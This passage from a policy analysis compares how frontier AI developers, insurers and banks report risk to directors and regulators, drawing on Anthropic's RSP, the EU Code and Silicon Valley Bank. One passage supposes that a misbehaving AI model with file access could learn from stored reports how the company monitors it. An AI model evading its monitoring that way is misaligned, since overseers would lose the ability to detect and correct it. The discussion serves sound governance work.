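Commitment 8 of the Code (Measure 8.1), in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. The Code presumes the following arrangement to be sufficient. A committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, oversees how the company assesses and reduces risk. The executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates. At least one other senior executive, perhaps a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and must not be responsible for research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit checks whether the whole process is adequate and tells the board.

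This gives directors a source of information other than the people who want to release the model. A head of product may sincerely believe that a safeguard works, but also has reasons to hope it does. A chief risk officer has fewer such reasons, and an internal auditor who reports to the board can tell directors that both are wrong. The risk officer and the auditor are only partly independent, since they too work for the company and may own its shares. The Code also mentions outside auditors, but only "as appropriate".

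Under Measure 8.2, the company's governing bodies must monitor whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook. Safety testers may need the same chips that other teams want for training the next model, and a company can weaken a test by giving the testers too little time on them.

The Code allows a signatory to give the oversight role to "another suitable independent body (such as a council or board)", so a developer could appoint a safety council and leave its directors with a much smaller role. The two measures also do not specify how often the overseeing body must receive a report, what the report must contain or whether it must arrive before a release. A company could therefore set up the required oversight and still report a new model to that body only after launching it.

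### Anthropic's approval procedure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, sets out in some detail what directors receive. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, the company produces a Risk Report every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The report and their criticisms go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with the development or deployment that depends on it.

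They do not have to share the report until they have approved it. They must then "promptly" share it, along with their decisions and the internal criticisms, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects directors. Under an earlier version of the policy, the Trust received deployment decisions before the company went ahead, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The change in timing weakens the procedure, because directors and trustees who disagree must now try to reverse a decision instead of influencing it. But they do receive the report and the staff's objections, which is more than most boards can expect.

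Anthropic can also deploy a model between Risk Reports. If the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks the company has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis, but the policy does not require directors to see it first. When the company starts using certain high-risk models internally between reports, the next Risk Report must review how the company made those decisions and whether they still appear reasonable.

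The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to proceed. This is the argument that a company's own models add relatively little risk because other developers' models already pose similar risks. For example, Anthropic might conclude that AI poses a high risk across the industry, but that withholding its own model would barely reduce that risk while a rival sells a comparable model. In these cases, the report must compare competitors' models and safeguards with Anthropic's and explain how the comparison affected the assessment.

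It makes sense to require more scrutiny here, because every developer can use the same argument at once. As Stelling and colleagues note, a company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline against which the others measure themselves. But the policy does not define a "major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include interpreting the policy. So the officer may decide whether the directors get a vote, and without one, the officer's own decision is final.

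A model could pose a serious risk without triggering this rule if management's case for the model does not depend heavily on competitors. Williams and Freund suggest in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company could require board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level, which they consider a relatively small burden. One objection is that part-time directors may lack the expertise to judge the evidence and so approve whatever management recommends. That danger is real, but it seems a better reason to give directors more time and independent advice than to tell them afterwards.

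Under the policy, directors also receive quarterly updates on reports that staff may have broken it, confirmed or not, and prompt notice of any confirmed case that involves a material safety risk. Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one director. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. In April 2026, Anthropic added a requirement to brief the Trust regularly on model training, test results and safeguards, and gave the Trust the power to request an external review. The policy does not require similar briefings for the board, though directors may well receive them anyway.

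The Risk Report a board receives may differ in scope from the company's legal filings. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, including threats to human existence, and addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. Williams and Freund think the information in Risk Reports is broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the Code call for. Even so, a director and a Californian official who both read that catastrophic risk is low may be reading about different sets of harms.

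### Boards at other developers

OpenAI gives its directors more formal power over individual decisions. Under its framework, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, staff submit reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations. The company's leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk, and can act without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can then review the decision and demand further information, and the board can reverse it. However, the committee's power to demand information is of little use if its members do not know that a troubling test result exists.

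The published frameworks of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta give directors a much smaller role or none. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that reviewed its decisions, but a later version refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Outsiders cannot tell from this whether directors of Alphabet, its parent company, see the results. Microsoft assigns risk decisions to designated senior executives and makes its framework subject to independent internal audit, which could give its board a useful check. Meta's framework refers to a leadership team. All these documents date from before February 2026, and companies revise them often, so newer versions may exist.

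Stelling and colleagues, working for SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% meant a framework did not mention a practice, and 100% meant it met the highest standard. The median governance score was 20%. Anthropic scored highest with 49%, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. Microsoft scored 24%, Meta 15%, Google DeepMind 11% and the Canadian developer Cohere, in last place, 7%. The results for the practices that matter most to directors were as follows.

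| Practice | Highest score | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee overseeing risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%; nine at 10% or below |
| Oversight body outside the board | Anthropic, 75% | Google DeepMind 10%; ten at 0% |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | G42 and Cohere 25%; nine at 0% |
| Staff or bodies that can challenge management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | Anthropic 25%; seven at 10% or below |
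| Internal audit of AI risk | Microsoft, 50% | Seven at 0% |
| Risk reports to senior management and the board | Anthropic and OpenAI, 75% | G42 and Amazon 50%; xAI and Cohere 0% |

A developer that matched its peers' best practice on every governance criterion would score 75% for governance, 55 percentage points above the median. This gap was the largest in the study. For risk analysis, the best practices combined would score only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that nobody may yet know how to measure frontier AI risks well, whereas banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. If that is right, developers could improve their governance quickly by adopting existing methods.

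The scores measure what companies have published, so a low score does not prove that a board is poorly informed. Microsoft's directors may receive excellent briefings that its framework never mentions, and a company with an impressive framework may ignore it. The study scored Anthropic on the version of its policy that preceded the February 2026 rewrite, and SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Small differences between scores mean little, because the study's discussion gives some governance scores that differ from those in its results, such as 39% for OpenAI instead of 35%. These problems are much less likely to account for the broad pattern, particularly the fact that nine developers' frameworks contain almost nothing about a board committee.

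### What a board needs beyond the disclosures

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March. In tests, its system for detecting misuse misses one harmful request in ten. Engineers believe they could halve the miss rate with six more weeks of work. A Model Report for the AI Office would have to give the test results and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, but it would not have to include the engineers' estimate.

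To decide sensibly, directors need to see the realistic options side by side. Here, those might be to release the model on time, offer it only to vetted customers at first, or wait until mid-April. For each option, management should estimate the residual risk, the lost revenue and any harm that delay itself could cause, such as leaving users on an older and less secure model. The estimates will be rough, and management should state how rough. None of the required disclosures has to include this comparison, because their purpose is to explain or justify what the company has chosen.

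The board also needs to know who disagrees. If the head of testing thinks that real attackers would get past the detector far more often than one time in ten, directors should read that argument, the evidence for it and management's reply. The Model Report covers how outside evaluators influenced the decision but does not require an account of disagreement among staff. Under SB 53, an objection reaches directors only if an employee files it as a report of serious danger or a breach of the act. Anthropic's practice of passing on internal criticism comes closer to what directors need, though it would help more if they received the criticism before the decision.

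Management may also be reluctant to put shortages in writing. Under the Code, the Model Report describes the access and resources that evaluators had, but it need not list what they requested and did not get. Three weeks of testing may look generous to the AI Office, but directors who learn that the team requested eight would probably ask what the team left out. Directors can hardly oversee resources, as Measure 8.2 expects, if they see only the budget that management approved.

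Management should also tell directors how far competition explains the release date, for example if a rival plans to launch in the same week or a large customer has threatened to leave. These may be good reasons to hurry, but they are commercial, and directors should be able to separate them from the evidence that the model is safe. Anthropic's policy requires an analysis of competitors only when the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, but competition can affect a release date even when it isn't part of the safety argument.

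Finally, a board report has to list which decisions are due and by when. Boeing's directors received something of this kind in December 2022, in a presentation that rated staffing, quality, suppliers and factory conditions as risks to the planned production rate and showed that management had pushed its target dates back by months. A developer's report could give the last date on which each option remains open. If the company is due to sign contracts with its launch customers on 10 February, a board meeting on 20 February is too late to delay the release at reasonable cost, even though the model will not be released until March.

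## How insurers and banks share one risk assessment between directors and supervisors

For about a decade, insurers and large banks have had to report the same risks to both directors and supervisors. A European insurer may send its supervisor the same report it wrote for internal use. In the United States, an executive must sign a statement that the insurer's directors have received a copy of the report sent to the regulator. The banking rules focus on the data behind the reports.

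### The European insurer's own assessment

An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, so it needs enough capital to survive a run of bad years. EU law sets a minimum, which most insurers calculate with a standard formula. Because no formula fits every company, Article 45 of Solvency II, the EU's insurance directive, also requires each insurer to make its own estimate, the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). Suppose an insurer mainly covers houses along one stretch of coast. It might need €400 million of capital under the formula but €520 million under its own storm scenarios. The ORSA should show that difference and cover risks the formula leaves out, such as reputational damage.

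Under the *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment* (2015) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, an insurer's board approves a policy that sets the methods, the data standards, the frequency of stress tests and the events that would trigger an extra assessment. Staff identify the material risks, test bad scenarios, and estimate what capital or other protection the insurer needs over its planning period. They also check whether the insurer will keep meeting the legal minimum and whether its risks depart significantly from the formula's assumptions. Directors are supposed to steer this work and challenge the results, and the insurer's records should show how they did so. Once the board approves the results, the insurer uses them in its business plans and product design. It repeats the assessment at least once a year, and Article 45, in the text EIOPA reproduces, requires a new one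 "without any delay" after a significant change in the insurer's risks.

Directors have a stronger position here than under Anthropic's policy, where two executives approve the Risk Report and usually share it with the board afterwards.

Each ORSA produces a detailed record, an internal report and a report for the supervisor. The last two can be the same document. The explanatory text accompanying the guidelines, though not the guidelines themselves, allows an insurer to submit its internal report if it considers that report detailed enough for supervisory purposes. This assumes that the company first writes for its own decisions and then considers whether the supervisor needs anything more. The opposite order would give directors a document written to satisfy an official. EIOPA warns against this kind of exercise, stating that an insurer does not comply "by producing only a report or by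 filling templates".

An insurance group with subsidiaries in several countries can also, with its supervisors' approval, write one ORSA document covering all of them. The group must explain how each subsidiary's board took part and how the document's structure lets the lead supervisor separate out the part that each of the other supervisors needs. An AI developer that answers to regulators in California, New York and the EU has a similar problem, but no lead supervisor exists to approve a single report for all three.

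In 2026, EIOPA consulted on deleting about 83 of 294 Solvency II guidelines, including some on the ORSA, because they repeat other rules or describe what insurers now do anyway. The revised set takes effect on 30 January 2027. *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) summarises the reply from Europe's actuaries, who suspect that insurers may behave consistently only because the guidelines exist.

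### The American statement that directors have a copy

American states regulate insurance, and their regulators draft model laws together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). NAIC's *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012) requires insurers to conduct an ORSA at least once a year and whenever their risks change significantly. It exempts an insurer that collects less than $500 million in annual premiums if its group collects less than $1 billion.

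US regulators receive less than European ones. The insurer files an ORSA Summary Report, a "high-level summary" of the assessment, no more than once a year. Its main parts, set out in a manual by NAIC (2014), cover the insurer's system for managing risk, the risks themselves, and the group's current and future capital. The insurer must keep the supporting documents and give them to the regulator on request. It can instead file existing reports that together contain the required information, or a substantially similar report that it has already given to another state or a foreign supervisor. Neither California's AI act nor New York's has an equivalent option for the recurring reports.

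The chief risk officer, or another executive with the same responsibility, must sign the report. The signer attests, to the best of their belief and knowledge, that the insurer applies the process the report describes and that "the insurer's board of directors or the appropriate committee thereof" has received a copy. States have enacted this requirement nearly word for word, including California in its Insurance Code and Washington in *Chapter 48.05A RCW* (Washington State Legislature, 2023). California therefore requires this attestation from insurers, but SB 53 does not require it from AI developers.

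The executive attests only that the report was delivered, and could sign truthfully even if the directors hadn't read it or disagreed with all of it. Management could also give directors a second, more worrying paper that the regulator never sees. But if the executive is honest, the attestation prevents a regulator from learning of a risk from a report that the directors never received. The copy must reach the board or committee before the executive signs, because the attestation is that delivery has already happened.

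Insurers can file these reports with some confidence that nobody will use them in a private lawsuit. The model act exempts the reports from public records requests, subpoenas and discovery (the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over documents), and bars private litigants from using them as evidence. Giving a report to the regulator does not waive any legal privilege in it, though the regulator can still use it in its own enforcement.

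Some insurers send regulators a copy of their report that marks every change since the previous year, though no rule requires it. The regulators' analysts found these copies helpful, according to NAIC working notes. Directors who receive a long report every year would presumably find them helpful too.

### Signed capital statements and common data in banks

Banks have a counterpart to the ORSA called the internal capital adequacy assessment process, or ICAAP. A bank estimates how much capital it needs for all its material risks, including those the standard minimum requirement does not cover. Its supervisor reviews the estimate and can demand more capital. In the euro area, the European Central Bank's 2018 ICAAP guide says that the ECB expects a bank's management body, which includes its non-executive directors, to produce and sign a yearly statement on whether the bank has enough capital.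 This commits directors more firmly than the American attestation, because the body that oversees the bank takes a position on whether its capital is adequate. Directors who thought the bank was short of capital would have to say so or sign a statement they did not believe.

A signed conclusion is of little use if the figures behind it are wrong. In the 2008 financial crisis, many banks could not add up their risks. A bank might have lent to the same company through a dozen subsidiaries, each with its own computer system, and had no quick way to find the total. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, responded in 2013 with *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, usually known as BCBS 239. It has 11 principles for banks and three for supervisors.

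Under these principles, a bank should aim for a "single authoritative source" of data for each type of risk, keep a dictionary so that terms mean the same thing across the bank, and reconcile its reports with the underlying data. Reports may omit only information that would not affect a decision. Directors decide what information they need, should know what the reports cannot cover, and should tell management when a report does not meet their needs. Supervisors can test whether a bank follows the principles by asking for figures at short notice.

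The principles apply to a bank's internal risk reports, and the Basel Committee suggests only that banks may benefit from extending them to supervisory reporting. But the principles grew out of a recommendation that both banks and supervisors should be confident that internal reports capture risks accurately. Under the principles, each report should also suit its reader, so a bank can give directors and supervisors different documents, provided that both draw on the same figures.

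Few banks have fully managed this. The largest were supposed to comply with the Basel Committee's risk data principles by January 2016. The committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) found that, as of June 2022, only two of 31 banks fully complied with every principle, and no principle had full compliance from all 31. Kutler's *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (2026) cites PwC figures showing that the average rating, on a scale from 1 to 4, had risen by just 0.03 since 2019. Ratings for the accuracy of risk reports had fallen.

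Full compliance is a strict test, and most of the ratings supervisors gave were "largely compliant" or better, meaning that only minor work remained. Still, some banks considered themselves fully compliant while they were still repairing serious faults in their data after years of work. The Basel Committee blamed old and fragmented computer systems, underfunded programmes and inattentive boards. Supervisors mostly sent letters or ordered reviews, and very rarely used stronger powers, such as limiting a bank's business. The Committee's latest statement, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), gives no new count but reports that some banks still struggle to produce accurate figures on request, particularly in a crisis.

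AI developers should find this easier because they are young companies with a few important models, while a century-old bank may have thousands of systems inherited from mergers. But developers' figures are harder to define. The share of harmful requests that a filter blocks depends on which requests the testers used, which version of the model they tested and how hard they tried to get past the filter. If directors read 95% and the AI Office reads 90%, both figures may be correct results of different tests. A dictionary of the kind BCBS 239 describes would at least show that the tests differed.

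### What Silicon Valley Bank's directors did not know

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors, and its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and California closed the bank the next day. The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review within months. According to its *Key Takeaways*, the bank's full board "did not receive adequate information from management about risks" and did not hold management to account.

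The Federal Reserve's more detailed chapter, *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, shows how this happened. For years, the bank exceeded its limits on a measure of how changes in interest rates would affect its long-term value. Management told the board's Risk Committee about the breaches, but the board's statement of how much risk it would accept did not include the measure, and the reviewers found no evidence that the full board knew. The insurers' attestation would not have caught this, because it requires only that a copy go to "the appropriate committee".

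Supervisors heard about at least one matter before the directors did. On 24 May 2022, management talked to supervisors about its efforts to retain deposits, and in June and July it gave them the results of a new stress test that revealed weaknesses. The board's papers contained no substantive report on deposit trends in 2022 until the last quarter of that year. A rule that directors must see whatever supervisors see could have brought the board's discussion forward by several months, although nobody can know whether the board would have used the time well.

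The bank also made its risks look smaller without reducing them. At the end of August 2022, its 30-day stress test showed a shortfall of about $18 billion in ready funds. In October, management changed two assumptions, which lowered the amount the test required by about $13 billion. Directors and supervisors who received the new figure would both have been misled, even though their reports matched. An AI developer could do much the same by raising the test score at which it considers a model dangerous. Its reports should show any such change alongside the result under the old threshold.

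The reviewers also thought the bank's materials from August 2022 seemed focused on complying with new standards and answering supervisors' findings, when they should have focused on managing the bank's actual risks. Any shared report carries this danger. If management knows a supervisor will read the board's paper, it may fill the paper with evidence of compliance and leave the directors to work out whether the company is in trouble.

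Supervisors who did receive warnings failed to act on them quickly enough. They told the bank in May 2022 that its board's oversight was inadequate, yet in August they still judged that it had enough ready funds. The Federal Reserve has since ordered a new review. Its announcement, *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, notes that its own staff carried out the first review quickly and with a limited scope. According to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*, the initial findings blame a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among supervisory staff rather than deregulation. Before those findings, a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had questioned the independence of the consulting firm the Federal Reserve hired. The dispute is mainly about why supervisors were slow rather than what the directors knew.

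### How far the comparison holds for frontier AI

The largest difference between insurers and AI developers is in how they can respond to the result of a risk assessment. An insurer that finds itself €120 million short can raise capital, buy cover from another insurer or sell fewer policies. Money is a reasonable remedy because the losses are financial and the insurer can estimate them from decades of claims. Capital cannot make up for a model that helps someone start an epidemic, and developers have no long record of such events to calculate the odds from. An AI developer's assessment therefore has to end in a decision about the model, such as whether to release it or add safeguards, and usually cannot rest on a single number.

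AI developers could not adopt one part of BCBS 239. The Basel Committee lets banks use expert judgement in place of complete data only as an exception, whereas nearly every estimate of catastrophic risk from AI depends on such judgement. But the Committee also requires banks to document how their experts reached a judgement so that it can be independently reviewed, and developers could adopt that rule unchanged. The ORSA is easier to apply to AI because EIOPA expects insurers to include risks they cannot quantify, and to explain how they will manage those risks and why.

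Regulators supervise AI developers much less closely than large banks. A large bank has a dedicated team of supervisors who meet its managers regularly, inspect its work on site and can read its board papers. AI developers face only the European Commission's small evaluation unit and state offices that cannot independently check what they receive. An attestation about the board would therefore be harder to verify at an AI developer. But the AI Office can demand documents, and a record of when directors received a report is easy to check, especially compared with a claim about how dangerous a model is.

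Confidentiality is also weaker for AI developers than for insurers. California's and New York's acts exempt reports from public-records requests, but neither appears to protect them from subpoenas or use in private lawsuits, as insurers' reports are protected. A developer's lawyers therefore have more reason than an insurer's to remove candid passages before a report leaves the company. Transparency reports are also public, so a report written for directors and supervisors would still need a separate version without the details that could help an attacker.

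The attestation would be the easiest part to borrow, and a developer could adopt it without waiting for legislation. Given what happened at Silicon Valley Bank, the executive should attest that every director, not just a committee, received the report, and state the date. To close the gap in the insurers' version, the executive could also confirm that management has not given the board a materially different assessment of the same risk, or attach an explanation if it has.

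## Choosing between one report, linked versions and separate reports

An attestation that directors received the regulator's report does little good if they cannot use it. A developer can give every reader the same document, write linked versions for different readers from one base report, or keep the board report separate from the compliance reports. Linked versions usually work best for a large developer that answers to several authorities, because its readers need different amounts of detail but should rely on the same facts.

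### Who writes each one, and what goes wrong

In the simplest design, the safety team writes one risk report, lawyers check it against each law, and directors, regulators and the public all read the same text. This takes the least work and prevents the developer from telling different readers different things. But a report that everyone reads must be safe to publish. The EU's Code requires a description of every security measure, and developers must give the AI Office the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. A report that satisfied the Code could therefore help an attacker if it were published. Writers are likely to leave out the sensitive details, which would make the report too thin for the Code and also keep those details from directors.

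A milder form of this design gives directors and authorities the same confidential document and the public a summary, which avoids part of the problem. European insurers may do much the same with their internal risk reports.

With linked versions, the safety team writes the base report, and a small group that includes at least one engineer and one lawyer prepares a version for each reader. The extra work is keeping the versions consistent. Suppose a developer under all three regimes releases one model in a quarter. It owes one transparency report that can serve both states, a Model Report, and an internal-use summary for each state. The board report is a fifth document, and all five may mention how often the misuse filter fails. If a late retest raises the measured failure rate from 5% to 10%, somebody has to correct all five, and the most likely error is updating four and missing one.

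Separate reports have separate authors, so a chief risk officer might write for the board while legal or policy staff write the disclosures. Each team can write for its own reader and keep its own timetable, but the same engineers have to answer two sets of questions, and the developer pays for two rounds of review. The reports can also contradict each other without anyone intending to mislead. The board report's authors might ask how often a safety filter fails against a skilled attacker and hear 20%, while the disclosure's authors ask how often it fails on the standard test and hear 5%. The reports then contradict each other if both teams call their figure "the filter's failure rate".

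### The case for a shared report

Maheshwari and colleagues make the fullest argument for common reporting in their April 2026 guide to reports on internal use. They argue that because the laws leave developers wide discretion over what these reports contain, a single demanding standard would fill the gap and let readers compare companies. They also think the stakes are rising because AI is taking over more of the research inside these companies, where outsiders see little. Regular, detailed reports may therefore be one of the few ways to catch a risk before it causes harm.

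To keep the work manageable, a report's depth should match how far the risk has grown since the last one, and a developer can cite recent tests that are still valid instead of running them again. In a quarter when little has changed, the report may largely repeat the earlier argument with updated figures.

The guide deliberately asks for more than the legal minimum, though, so a developer that sent the full report to California would be volunteering statements, any of which could later prove wrong. It can avoid this by keeping the full text as its base report and sending the state a summary.

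Developers can reuse evidence across reports more easily than conclusions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, the EU's Code and voluntary commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and reduce them. They differ on which risks they cover and how severe a harm must be to count. A developer can send the same test results to regulators in California and the EU, but the conclusion that a risk is not catastrophic may be correct under one regime's definition and irrelevant under the other's.

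The most practical complaint about separate reports is that they duplicate work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that uncoordinated efforts in the field could repeat one another and cause confusion over what applies where. The paper covers methods of managing risk and leaves reporting out of its scope, but the same duplication occurs within a company when two teams ask the same engineers the same questions.

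The Code lets developers avoid some of the repetition. A Model Report may refer to reports or notifications that the developer has already given the AI Office. It may also cover several models if the risk work on one makes no sense without the others, which might be true of a small model trained on a larger one's output and placed behind the same filter. But a developer cannot refer to a summary it has given only to California, and unrelated models still need separate reports.

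Supporters of sharing can also point to Silicon Valley Bank, whose supervisors heard about at least one problem before its directors did. If directors and regulators work from the same base report, directors can prepare for the questions regulators are likely to ask, and regulators can ask what the board did about a particular finding.

### Whether writers become guarded

The most serious objection to a single report is that people write less candidly when a regulator will read it. An engineer might tell directors, "We ran out of time and guessed," but write "Testing was proportionate to the available schedule" if the AI Office will also read the report.

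The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes a version of this argument. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that the exchange of safety information among companies, governments and researchers quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. If joining a forum can trigger a duty to report, "organizations will rationally limit what they share". The Forum therefore wants separate channels for separate purposes. Its members know the problem at first hand, but they also have an obvious interest in reporting less. Still, the reasoning applies to board reports too, and the fear has some basis in law. SB 53 binds large developers to their own frameworks, so honestly reporting a skipped test can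 amount to admitting a violation.

Separate reports protect candour less than they seem to, because the AI Office has the power to demand documents and could obtain a private board paper. If a developer writes frankly to its board but gives its regulator a more polished account, the two reports would also be evidence of the difference.

A better option is a supplement written only for the board. It would contain information that directors need but no authority has requested, such as the cost of a delay, the options management rejected and the objections of staff. The supplement should be allowed to add to the base report, but not to give a different estimate of the same risk. Anthropic similarly gives directors criticisms from staff that its policy does not require it to publish.

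Lawmakers could make developers less afraid of frank disclosure. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes confidential quarterly filings on how far AI has automated AI research. Developers would not be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone, and they would be protected if they corrected their own mistakes in good faith, but knowingly false statements would bring penalties. These protections would help only up to a point, because the blueprint offers no immunity under other laws. Somebody could still sue over conduct described in a frank filing.

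### Too much detail and the wrong headings

A single report could also overwhelm directors with detail. Under the Code's rule on samples, the report on a model that went through 40 relevant evaluations would include at least 200 samples, as well as the methods and scores. Few part-time directors would notice one alarming result in so much material, but management could truthfully say that the board had received it.

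Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from a non-profit coalition, warns companies that "lengthy disclosures and unnecessary details can obscure material information". It treats information as material if it helps someone make a decision, and advises companies to ignore any item in a reporting standard that would produce no material information. That advice concerns financial and sustainability standards, and a developer cannot omit part of a Model Report just because it considers that part immaterial. But the test suits the board's version, which could run to ten pages and cover only what might change a director's vote.

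If management selects those ten pages, it may choose material that reflects well on itself. Directors should therefore have access to the whole base report, and the chief risk officer would be a safer editor than the head of product.

A subtler problem is that legal definitions can leave out risks that directors need to know about. If lawyers build the shared report around SB 53, its headings will be the causes and thresholds in the act. A plausible accident that could kill 30 people might not get a heading because it falls below those thresholds, though any sensible director would consider it serious. The hospital hacking test described earlier might not get one either. The EU's wider list is a better starting point, but its purpose is also to define a legal duty.

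The remedy is to organise the base report by what could happen and add the legal labels afterwards. Each finding would have a label showing whether it concerns a catastrophic risk under the state laws, a systemic risk under the Code, both or neither. Directors would read all the findings, and compliance staff could pick out the ones they need.

### More readers and more leaks

A report on a model's dangers may describe how to get past the model's safeguards, and each additional reader could lose the report or pass it on. Until July 2026, Anthropic committed to giving complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Under the current version of its policy, at least 200 employees get the complete report, and other staff with regular clearance get a copy with minimal redactions. The policy's stated reason is that some information matters to the risk assessment but is too sensitive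 to circulate throughout a growing company.

Maheshwari and colleagues advise developers to consider that a misbehaving AI system might get hold of what they report. For instance, a model with access to the company's files could learn from a carelessly stored report how the company monitors it.

Keeping the reports separate would not solve this, since the AI Office must receive the sensitive material in any case, and it might make the problem worse by putting two sensitive documents into circulation. The developer can, however, control how much each of the other readers gets. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes three tiers for the results of biological risk tests: public, shared only with networks of trusted experts, and private. A developer could apply the same idea to its base report by moving technical detail into restricted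 annexes. Directors need to know that a safeguard has a weakness, how serious it is and when engineers will fix it. They rarely need to know how to exploit it, and a director who does want that detail can read the annex at the company's offices.

### Anthropic's mixed arrangement

Anthropic combines linked versions with separate compliance documents. Its Risk Reports come in several versions drawn from the same source, for directors, employees, outside reviewers and the public. They use the company's own definition of catastrophic risk and leave differing legal requirements to other documents, so that the company can keep its policy focused on the risks it considers most important "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face".

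Anthropic introduced one of those other documents, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). The framework is for complying with SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and sets out what the company regards as best practice, even where that differs from the law.

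Under this arrangement, what directors read about does not depend on statutory headings. The policy's four capability thresholds include AI that automates or dramatically speeds up AI research, a risk that the announcement of the compliance framework does not list. The compliance framework, in turn, covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats, while the policy's thresholds concern only chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. Risk Reports must cover at least the threshold subjects and may well cover more, and the compliance framework may have changed since December 2025. Still, the policy promises directors the Risk Reports but not the compliance documents, so a director who read only the required minimum could learn a great deal about automated research and little about cyberattacks, while an official in California could have the opposite gap.

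Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the binding framework may also benefit the company legally, because missing an ambitious goal is less likely to break the law if the goal appears only in the policy. Anthropic does not give this as a reason for the separation. The drawback for outsiders is that the promises that matter most to safety may be the hardest to enforce.

A short bridging table would fix much of this. For each threat, it would list the documents that cover it, their conclusions, and whether any differences come from definitions or evidence. Both the board and the compliance staff should receive the table.

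### Common templates

The choice of design would matter less if every authority accepted the same form, but they do not. Maheshwari and colleagues encourage industry groups or regulators to produce standard templates for reports on internal use. The Frontier Model Forum, the obvious industry group to do this, has yet to produce one. Its *Publications* page lists briefs and technical reports up to the end of July 2026 on thresholds, evaluations, outside assessments and many other topics, but no template for a risk report.

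METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might write one framework, drawing mainly on the EU's Code and secondarily on SB 53 and AI companies' existing policies. This suggests that a single text can largely serve both the EU and the US. But a framework describes how a company will assess its models, and it is easier to agree on a common plan than on a common verdict about a particular model. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* reports that the European Commission has also published a form for serious incidents, which standardises one narrow kind of report.

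Partnership on AI's draft adds questions about AI to the financial and sustainability standards that companies already use, rather than creating a new standard, partly to avoid duplication. A chart in the draft matches eight kinds of report with six groups of readers, including investors, regulators, insurers and safety researchers. No report in the chart is a primary source for all six groups, which counts against using one document for everyone. Directors are not among the six groups, though the draft's questions cover whether a company's board receives and signs off the results of the AI risk assessment.

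ARI's quarterly filings would be uniform, and a developer that complied with the federal rules would also satisfy any state requirement that covered the same conduct and was no stricter. This would remove some filings. States could still demand more, as Illinois already does. CSIS describes further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

A developer should therefore avoid building its reporting around any one form. It can fill in each new template from the base report, so that when a template changes, only that version has to change. A template also makes a separate compliance report easier to write, and so more tempting, but the staff who fill it in may then stop talking to those who write for the board.

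### Which design suits which developer

A developer's size matters because the heavier state duties fall only on large developers and the Code lets smaller companies give less detail in their Model Reports. Each additional regime makes it harder for one text to satisfy everyone. Sensitive work calls for fewer readers and more annexes. When these factors conflict, sensitivity should take priority because a leak, unlike a clumsy report, cannot be corrected afterwards.

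If a company is listed on a stock market, its readers also include investors, who want to know what could affect its cash flow and value. Partnership on AI distinguishes these financial effects from effects on people and society. A model that helps with biological weapons might gravely endanger the public but have little effect on next year's revenue. Securities filings therefore need their own text, but whoever writes them should check every statement about a model's safety against the base report.

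The directors of a large group's parent company may cover cloud computing, advertising and frontier AI in one meeting. They will probably need a separate group report, and someone should reconcile it with the AI unit's base report and sign the result.

| Size | Regimes | Listing | Sensitivity | Suitable design | Main precaution |
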